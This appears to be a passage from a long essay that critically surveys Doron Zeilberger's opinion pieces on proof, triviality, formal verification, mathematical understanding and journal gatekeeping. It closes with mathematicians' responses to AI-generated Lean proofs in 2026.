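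A trivial theorem is normally an easy one, but Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years. In *Opinion 84* (2007), Zeilberger grants that a proof can be easy to follow but hard to find, but he says that such a theorem is still trivial "a posteriori", once someone has the proof. This amounts to redefining "trivial" as "provable", which makes the claim that everything provable is trivial true by definition. No discovery could count against the claim, and it adds nothing to what we know about Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993 Zeilberger listed ten identities, starting with 2 + 2 = 4, and allowed that the last two, one of which was the Riemann hypothesis, might not be trivial yet. Under his definition, each of those two joins the other eight once it has a proof.

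Gessel told Zeilberger in *Responses to Opinion 36* that the argument from human memory was "neither convincing nor (what is worse!) interesting". Larsen objected that a longer proof is not necessarily deeper. In 1999 mathematicians knew that every odd number above some enormous bound is the sum of three primes. Larsen imagined a computer powerful enough to check all the smaller cases, which would extend the result to every odd number from 7 up. The new proof would be far longer than the old one but no deeper. For Larsen, a deep proof explains something and forces people to rearrange their thinking, and by that standard the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very deep.

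Zeilberger's claim is substantial if we take it to be about the length of proofs, and here he appeals to Gödel. In 1993 he correctly described Gödel's result that some short theorems have extremely long proofs. They must, because if there were a computable limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, given the length of the theorem, a computer could check every possible proof up to that limit. It could then decide whether any statement had a proof. Logicians have shown that no program can do this, so there is no such limit.

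In *Opinion 189* (2024), Zeilberger changes "some" to "most". He credits Gödel with showing that most short, decidable statements have very long proofs, and infers that anything we can prove must be trivial. When a reader, Lorenzo Sauras, asked for the reference, Zeilberger could not supply one. Sauras eventually got an answer from the logician Matthias Baaz, which Zeilberger added to the essay. Baaz described statements that no proof of length n leads to a contradiction. As n grows, their shortest proofs grow much faster than the statements do. This is one special family of statements about proofs themselves, and it does not show what share of all statements behave the same way.

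To get from "some" to "most", Zeilberger would need a way to count statements and a theorem about the count. Counting them is awkward because, for any statement B, the statement "0 = 0 or B" has a short proof. Proof length also depends on the axioms. Zeilberger noted in 1993 that adding an axiom can make proofs much shorter, so a theorem could be deep under one set of axioms and trivial under another. This is hard to reconcile with his phrase "in the eyes of God". Even if most statements were out of reach, mathematicians tend to choose problems that connect to something they already understand, rather than picking at random.

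Zeilberger is more relaxed in *Opinion 66*. He says there that proofs are "just another mathematical object", that looking for them is fun, and that there should be a spectrum of kinds of proof. This position is much easier to defend, and most of what he wants in practice follows from it.

### The case for and against formal checking

Zeilberger thinks that making ordinary proofs more rigorous is a waste of effort. *Opinion 94* (2009) is largely advice to Thomas Hales, who had used long computer calculations to prove the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees were still only 99 percent sure of the proof after years of work, so Hales set out to write a version that a proof assistant could check. Zeilberger called Hales one of his greatest heroes but told him to stop. He wrote that nothing would satisfy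 the doubters and that well-tested programs were already far more reliable than people. Hales continued, and his team finished the new version in 2014.

Zeilberger blames the Greeks, who derived theorems from axioms. He prefers the older tradition of Babylon, India and China, where mathematicians worked out procedures for calculating things. In Opinion 184 (2022), he calls Maple and similar systems the natural heirs of that tradition. He compares formalizing a known proof in Lean or Coq to speaking Pig Latin, which stops being fun after a couple of times. He was most alarmed to hear that colleagues were using these programs to teach undergraduates. In Opinion 189, he retells physicist Richard Feynman's story about some young rabbis who asked whether electricity is fire. Feynman was shocked to find that they only wanted to know whether they could use it on the Sabbath. Zeilberger was equally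 shocked that mathematicians use computers to keep deriving theorems from axioms, as Euclid did.

The best reply to Opinion 94 came from Arthan, in *Feedback to Opinion 94*. Programs always have bugs, but in the type of proof assistant that Hales used, every logical step passes through a small, fixed core, so a bug anywhere else cannot produce a false proof. Maple and Mathematica have no such safeguard and do not indicate how far to trust their answers. Arthan did not insist on total rigour, and suggested that a system could, for example, label a result as proved on the assumption that the WZ method is correct. This is close to Zeilberger's idea of stating openly how far a theorem has been proved.

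In *Opinion 112* (2010), Zeilberger complains that the *Annals of Mathematics* took years to accept Hales's proof but only a couple of months to accept one by Daniel Biss, in which Nikolai Mnev later found a serious flaw. He tells the story to argue that editors are prejudiced against computers, but it is also another reason one might want a computer to check what people write.

In *Proofs for a Price*, the philosopher of mathematics De Toffoli (2024) based her reply to the 1993 article on cases like that of Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist who found in 2013 that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was false. She uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that trained mathematicians accept as a proof but that may contain a serious mistake. Mathematicians cannot reliably tell simil-proofs from proofs, so they do not have the certainty that Zeilberger invites them to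 give up. De Toffoli expects computers to make mathematics more rigorous, and she rewrote his imaginary abstract to match. In her version, set around 2050, people have already found a convincing proof of the Goldbach conjecture, and a formal check would cost $1 million. Zeilberger conceded in a note to Opinion 189 that she was right about tomorrow, "unfortunately", but said that his own forecast was for the day after.

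The effort needed to check a proof has fallen faster than either of them expected. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that when mathematicians call a theorem proved, they mean they agree that only "massive rote coding work" separates it from a formal proof, and that none of them intends to do the coding. AI models now do this coding, and the largest AI results of 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, came as full proofs checked in Lean. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all the Lean proofs from OpenAI's October release and checking that they were consistent, without understanding any of them.

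Formal checking also exposes mistakes. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated a rival 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written entirely by a person, into Lean. They found 293 false statements and one step that was equivalent to the hypothesis. In 1993 Zeilberger expected absolute truth to become "more and more expensive", but for theorems like these it has become much cheaper. He could still be right about truths that neither people nor computers can prove, for which we may have to settle for probability.

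### What kind of understanding mathematicians want

A formal check can establish that a theorem is true without showing why. McBurnett quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Zeilberger has long argued that mathematicians want to understand the wrong thing. In Opinion 37, he recommended programming as the way to understand a subject, and one of his examples was Dixon's identity, a formula for a sum of cubed binomial coefficients. The WZ method proves this identity and hundreds of others, so he saw no point in understanding it in particular and found it more interesting that one method covers them all. In Opinion 84, he called this "meta-understanding". Mathematicians who hear that a certain 200-digit number is composite do not ask to see the multiplication, and he wanted them to treat the four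 colour theorem the same way, by understanding the algorithm and leaving the details to the computer.

This is persuasive for the WZ method, because people designed it and know why its certificates are valid. It applies poorly to Claude, because someone could know exactly how Anthropic trained the model and still have no idea why the primes are so evenly spread. Opinion 37 also contains a good argument for the older kind of understanding. In it, Zeilberger writes that Foata's human proof of Dixon's identity changed his life and helped lead him and David Bressoud to a proof of the q-Dyson conjecture, which was not routine. It is hard to see how Ekhad's one-line proof of the same identity could have done that.

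Dror Bar-Natan, another mathematician who programs a great deal, had raised this objection in *Responses to Opinion 36*. He counted 29 uses of "proof" and related words in Zeilberger's essay, and none of "idea". "Mathematics is not about proofs, it is about ideas", he told Zeilberger. Bar-Natan made this objection even though he shared Zeilberger's impatience with rigour. He thought that mathematicians' devotion to formal proof had made them leave path integrals, a basic tool of quantum physics, to the physicists.

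By 2022 Zeilberger valued human understanding even less. In *Opinion 182* (2022) he wrote that the goal of mathematics is knowledge, and that people would be lucky to see even the big picture of the algorithms that produce it. He called the logician Jeremy Avigad a human supremacist for defending "conceptual" mathematics. Avigad, puzzled, replied in *Jeremy Avigad's response to Opinion 182* (2022) that he thought he had defended computation against the conceptual view, and that "it's hard to tell what side anyone is on".

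The essay supports Avigad. In *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding* (2023), which first appeared in 2022, he describes the view that deep mathematics consists of finding the right concepts, observes that computer-heavy results such as Hales's do poorly by that standard, and asks whether the standard is too narrow. He reports that the mathematical elite regards "experimental mathematics" as a contradiction in terms, a view Zeilberger suspected him of sharing. But Avigad points out that ideas of understanding change. Descartes did not consider a geometry problem solved until he had turned his algebra back into a geometric construction, and nobody requires that now. Avigad also says that if computers answered questions like those of the Langlands program, mathematicians might decide that the program had not been so deep after all, in which case Zeilberger's opponents would be adopting his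 redefinition of "trivial".

After the Riemann proof, some of Zeilberger's opponents redefined the word "proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to understand a proof and share it. Mathematicians value proofs because, in principle, anyone with the right training can check one without trusting somebody else. In her 2024 article, De Toffoli imagined an extraterrestrial who could follow an argument with as many steps as there are atoms in the universe. She would not call that argument a proof, because the extraterrestrial could not share its understanding with us.

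They are right that something is missing, but it is confusing to call it the proof. Lean has established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that will not change when people learn to read the argument. It is also too early to call the argument unintelligible. Larsen had worried about an AI that would not even try to sketch its proof. But by McBurnett's account, within ten days of the announcement Rubinstein had directed three AI models in writing a 265-page exposition, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State had produced a 73-page version with Claude that identifies exactly which steps are taken on trust.

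Three months before the Riemann proof, the Fields medallist Terence Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a proof no human can properly explain is "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. Tao divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. When proofs were scarce, whoever found one usually helped with the later stages too. AI now produces proofs faster than people can take them through those stages, so Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for digesting what others have found. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

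He also warns against exposition that is too smooth. As a young man he learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling angrily through Bourgain's papers. An apology or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the author had trouble, and an AI that polishes the text may remove these signs.

One of Tao's arguments should appeal even to someone who cares only about knowledge. He points out that AI models trained on mathematics that people had spent centuries digesting. Zeilberger could answer that computers will soon do the digesting too. AI models largely wrote the expositions of the Riemann proof, which gives him some support.

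## The attack on the mathematical profession and how mathematicians received the series

Tao wants mathematicians to change what they give credit for. Zeilberger has wanted this since the mid-1990s, mainly because he thinks mathematicians rank one another by how fashionable their fields are. In Opinion 1 he complains that topologists consider themselves "the cream of mathematics" and have taken over the boards of the leading journals and the Fields Medal committee. The topologist Whitehead had called graph theory (the study of networks of points and lines) the slum of topology, and the title of Opinion 1 turns the insult back on topology.

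His evidence was the Jones polynomial, a formula that helps tell knots apart. Vaughan Jones found it while working on operator algebras, another "fancy" field, but Louis Kauffman and others showed that it could have come from graph theory. A knot diagram can be turned into a graph by shading its regions like a chessboard, putting a point in each shaded region, and joining two points wherever their regions meet at a crossing. If the strand alternately passes over and under itself, the Jones polynomial is a special case of the graph's Tutte polynomial. The Tutte polynomial also counts the ways to colour the points so that joined points have different colours. Other knots require a version of the Tutte polynomial that records the type of each crossing.

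Zeilberger expected the same to happen throughout mathematics, with computer algebra doing much of the work and making the "heavy tomes" of arrogant specialists obsolete. He wants computers to take over partly because specialists can no longer look down on anyone once a machine can derive their prestigious theorems by routine algebra. His example is weaker than he suggests, though. Graph theorists could have found the Jones polynomial, but they knew what to look for only after Jones had found it in the fancy field.

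Zeilberger also criticized his own field, combinatorics. In Opinion 5 he recalled a talk in which Gian-Carlo Rota described combinatorics as an ugly duckling that had grown into a swan called "algebraic combinatorics". Zeilberger warned that underdogs who become top dogs are "even worse than the old topdogs".

Opinion 126 extends the attack to pure mathematics as a whole. In July 2012, after physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the mathematician Edward Frenkel and the educator Ronald Ross wrote a newspaper article on the importance of mathematics. Zeilberger replied that the mathematics behind the discovery was quantum field theory, which physicists use very successfully without rigorous proofs. Frenkel and Ross had also mentioned RSA, a widely used encryption method that depends on a fact going back to Euler: if p and q are different primes and neither divides a, then dividing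 a^((p−1)(q−1)) by pq leaves a remainder of 1. For example, with p = 3, q = 5 and a = 2, the power is 2^8 = 256, which is 17 × 15 + 1. Zeilberger proves this fact in a few lines and says RSA would be just as useful if the evidence for it were only experimental. Nobody has proved that RSA is secure anyway, and someone might still find a fast way to factor pq.

He is right that people rely on RSA without a proof of its security. But RSA is also a good example of how number theory that Euler did for its own sake became useful two centuries later.

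His other complaint in Opinion 126 is that pure mathematicians no longer understand one another. He had made the same complaint three years earlier, in Opinion 104 (2009), after a regional meeting of the American Mathematical Society. The meeting consisted of 22 small meetings that ran in parallel, with no interaction between them, and shared only "the coffee, tea, and donuts".

Zeilberger blames the same habits for bad teaching. In the title of Opinion 28, he calls it "Child-Abuse" to teach proofs to high-school pupils and to students who are not majoring in mathematics. In the title of Opinion 128, he blames "Premature Abstraction, and Unrealistic Expectations" for how badly professors teach. One reason, he writes in Opinion 126, is that professional mathematicians also teach science and engineering students and impose a "rigorous-or-nothing" philosophy on them. He wants every undergraduate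 majoring in mathematics to take a course in experimental mathematics, which uses computation to discover and support mathematical statements. He blames the teachers rather than the pupils, as he did in his letter at seventeen, but Opinion 126 offers no evidence that students would learn more his way.

### Journals and the arXiv

Many of the later complaints are about desk rejection, in which an editor turns down a paper without sending it to referees. In *Opinion 153* (2016) Zeilberger defends a student whose paper on core partitions, a topic in combinatorics, the *European Journal of Combinatorics* rejected within days as not interesting enough. He decided that the editors had seen the phrases "computer-assisted proof" and "explicit expressions" and read no further. He calls this "key-word" prejudice and considers it as bad as racism. He suggests that editors with too many submissions hold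 a lottery and tell the losers that this is how they were rejected.

His guess about the editors' motives may be right, but a quick rejection is poor evidence for it, because editors reject many kinds of paper quickly. He has better evidence about the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. On 1 April 2015 he posted a hoax in which the journal rejected a proof of a famous conjecture. Four days later he added that he really had resigned from its board because it rejected excellent papers for being "only experimental mathematics". He had made the hoax's referee report by lightly editing a real one. Together with George Andrews's "only experimental" verdict on the Rademacher disproof, this shows that some editors and referees did count computation against a paper.

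In *Opinion 156* (2016), Zeilberger asks why journals still exist when mathematicians look for new work on the arXiv, a free online archive of papers. He says journals satisfy a need for "inclusion-exclusion", a pun on a counting rule in combinatorics, and that editors enjoy rejecting papers because it makes them feel superior. He would have authors ask an expert to check each paper, thank the expert by name, and leave the question of which papers matter to the future. This would deal with correctness, but it would not help a hiring committee that has to judge a young mathematician before the importance of the work is clear. He accepts that people without permanent jobs still need journals.

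*Opinion 178* (2020) turns this into advice about investment. The journal *Algebraic Combinatorics* had invited him to contribute to an issue in honour of two old friends. He and Manuel Kauers sent a paper, and five weeks later an editor returned it without refereeing because it was unlikely to meet the journal's standards of "depth and originality". Zeilberger then reasoned about the "expected gain" from submitting a paper. If p is the chance of acceptance, G the prestige gained and L the pain of rejection, this comes to

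pG − (1−p)L

At a top journal, the chance of acceptance is small, but the gain from acceptance is large and the loss from rejection is close to zero, because the author knew acceptance was unlikely. At what Zeilberger calls a "fancy wannabe" journal, the gain is modest and rejection hurts, so the expected value of submitting can be negative. He leaves out that the chance of acceptance should be higher at the less selective journal, which could make the expected value positive again. He vowed never to submit to a journal again, except perhaps with students.

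By 2025, when he wrote *Opinion 193*, Zeilberger was posting his own papers, and those he wrote with Ekhad, only on the arXiv. The essay defends a paper by Eric Rowland and Jason Wu that the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* had rejected within days. His best argument against desk rejection, which he makes there, is that mathematicians are now specialists who can appreciate "at best 5 percent of mathematics", so an editor outside a paper's specialty is poorly placed to call it uninteresting. But he includes himself among the specialists, and still declares the paper more significant than most of what the *Transactions* publishes.

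Zeilberger has a personal stake in many of these essays. Opinions 121, 178 and 183 respond to rejections of his own papers, and *Opinion 87* (2008) concerns two of his submissions to the journal *Experimental Mathematics*. In others he defends students or people he admires. He often posts the rejection letter and links to the paper, so readers can judge the work, but they rarely get the editor's account. He has been less sympathetic to authors who wanted the prestige he attacks. When the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* rejected Friedrich Wehrung's solution of a fifty-year-old problem because it lacked interaction with other parts of mathematics, Zeilberger wrote in *Opinion 81* (2007) that he could not feel sorry for Wehrung.

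Some of Zeilberger's complaints don't depend on a paper's quality. In Opinion 195 he describes how Aurora Hiveley submitted a paper to the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* in February 2026 and learned it had been rejected when she checked the website, which showed the single word "DECLINED". The editor said he had sent a letter, but she could not find it. Zeilberger had been on the journal's first board in 1994.

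In 2022 the arXiv also rejected a one-page paper by Zeilberger that gave five proofs of the cosine addition formula, a standard result of school trigonometry. In *Opinion 183* (2022) he called the rejection "a low-point in my professional life". An appeal failed after at least three moderators had considered it, according to Greg Kuperberg, who had argued with him about Opinion 36 in 1999. Zeilberger proposed a new arXiv category, math.RE, for rejected papers and their authors' rebuttals. In the *Appendix to Opinion 183* (2022) he called the moderators "bouncers".

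Zeilberger thinks the arXiv should accept everything except gibberish and politically objectionable material. Its rules are stricter and let moderators decline a paper that lacks originality or significance. In *Opinion 191* (2025) he says the moderators generally do a good job, but protests their rejection of a paper by Jesús Guillera, who already had forty articles there. Less than four weeks later they accepted an expanded version. Either the protest or the added material may have helped.

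These cases support only part of his theory that prestige protects human proof from computers. Some referees looked down on computation, but proving the cosine formula doesn't require a computer, and Wehrung's problem was in lattice theory, an abstract branch of algebra. Editors seem to reject work from unfashionable subjects, including computation.

Zeilberger combined these complaints in Opinion 196, which he wrote after reading a *New York Times* article about the Leiden Declaration. In the declaration, 16 researchers urged mathematicians to set rules on transparency, attribution and peer review before AI reshapes the subject (Fortune, 2026). Michael Harris of Columbia University had called mathematicians "idealistic" in the article, and Zeilberger answered that their ideology "is not that nice". He described mathematics as about 100 "almost-mutually-exclusive fiefdoms" with a clear pecking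 order. He hoped that the snobbery would disappear along with the human mathematicians, and that computers would be "both wiser and kinder practitioners of math".

Zeilberger gives no reason to expect kindness from AI models. They learn from human writing, which includes opinions about which subjects are deep, and a journal could easily use a model to desk-reject papers faster.

### The rejection of Opinion 36

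The best record of how mathematicians reacted to one of the essays is the page *Responses to Opinion 36*, where Zeilberger collected replies to his appeal for programming over proving. In 1999 the editors of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, a magazine that goes to the society's members, rejected the essay, so he emailed it to people. His student Aaron Robertson suggested posting it to two internet discussion groups, sci.math and sci.math.research, and Zeilberger agreed.

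Ron Bruck, of the University of Southern California, wrote on sci.math.research that Zeilberger deserved a hearing as the inventor of such an important algorithm, and that the essay should have "stimulated discussion" in the *Notices*. But he asked whether readers were getting the whole story, since the editors might have requested changes that Zeilberger refused. Bruck had enjoyed the Opinions for years and knew that Zeilberger exaggerated. He defended the essay's publication more than its forecast, and thought people and machines might merge.

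Olivier Gerard would have loved to see the essay in print, but said that as editor he would have rejected it because the magazine's opinion column was too small for a proper debate. He thought rejection would give Zeilberger "a better case to make his opinions known" and told him that the editor's decision "serves you quite well". This is plausible in terms of the number of readers, since Kuperberg estimated that sci.math.research was about as widely read as the *Notices*. But he thought it had more amateur readers and fewer professionals, so Zeilberger probably lost some of the people whose working habits he wanted to change.

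David desJardins, who did see it, took it for "either lunacy or satire" and suspected that the editors had read it the same way. Simon Plouffe, known for his work on integer sequences and π, endorsed it "fully". He had spent 25 years computing and had long felt inferior because other mathematicians worked so differently. Marko Petkovšek, who had put the essay on his office door, guessed that only "a small percentage of mathematicians" would seriously support it.

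A distinguished statistician also encouraged Zeilberger, but asked him not to make the comment public, to avoid battling objectors. Zeilberger posted it without the statistician's name. There may have been more quiet support of this kind, but nobody can tell how much from a page of replies that Zeilberger assembled himself.

People read the essay and argued about it, but their replies do not show that it changed how anyone worked. Plouffe and Petkovšek were already using computers in the way Zeilberger recommended, and nobody on the page reports having learned to program because of him. Zeilberger suspected that "being too pushy backfires".

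Gerard's letter contains some evidence for the complaint about prestige. He wrote that established mathematicians usually left the programming to gifted graduate students, and that many of these students quit the field in disgust because others dismissed their work as "non-mathematical". But he disagreed with Zeilberger about the remedy. Gerard thought the heart of mathematics was finding a good way to represent the problem, not proving or programming.

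### Later readers

Gerard called his letter his own "Opinion #6", and Owen Lynch also borrowed the format. In *Opinion 1* (2023), Lynch praises Zeilberger as a "prophet of the computer-aided future" and agrees that much of mathematics is empty symbol pushing that feeds its authors' egos. But he calls it "preposterous" to blame infinity for this, since people can do useless mathematics with finite objects too.

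Other readers liked the essays for more personal reasons. In the blog post *Mathematics, Computers and Zeilberger* (2008), a mathematician who worries that a proof will fail, even after working out all the details, takes "comfort" from Opinion 91. There, Zeilberger says that complete certainty is impossible, even about 2 + 2 = 4, and that one can only try to make mathematics more reliable.

In 2013 the essays reached two larger audiences. The journalist Natalie Wolchover introduced Zeilberger and Ekhad to general readers in the article that described Ekhad's 37 triangle calculations. In December the *Notices*, which had refused Opinion 36 fourteen years earlier, printed Opinion 126. *Doron Zeilberger comments on experimental mathematics in AMS Notices* (2013), a post on an experimental mathematics blog, announced the publication. It matters somewhat that pure mathematicians' own society printed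 an attack on them in its magazine, but this is evidence only that an editor found the essay worth reading.

In April 2024 the society's *Bulletin* devoted a special issue to how computers are changing mathematics. In Opinion 189 Zeilberger complained that none of its articles cited him, and joked that he was lucky to live when the only punishment for heretics was "being ignored". He exempted Gil Kalai, who had mentioned him in a blog discussion of Andrew Granville's article from the issue. Granville then responded with comments that Zeilberger called "interesting", and the second part of the special issue carried De Toffoli's reply to Zeilberger's 1993 article. Philosophers and mathematicians do answer him, especially when he complains, but after three decades of essays, experts could still write about computers and mathematics without citing him.

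His influence is also hard to find in the debate of 2026, even where the conclusions resemble his. In Opinion 189 he predicted that mathematics would "become a science again". After the Riemann proof, Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, wrote that mathematicians were used to being "telescope and astronomer in one" and that AI was changing this. But the AI results are enough to explain why people now think so. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), Leslie Ann Goldberg, an Oxford computer scientist whose field overlaps with combinatorics, says she did not believe AI could solve major problems until she saw it for herself at the end of July 2026. Within two months a single prompt could settle some problems she had failed to solve.

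Goldberg also criticizes how mathematicians judge one another, and calls the situation "an existential crisis". She fears that this culture, combined with powerful AI, will leave no room for the young people who would have led the subject in twenty years. She wants to change the culture so that the profession survives, whereas Zeilberger hopes both will disappear.
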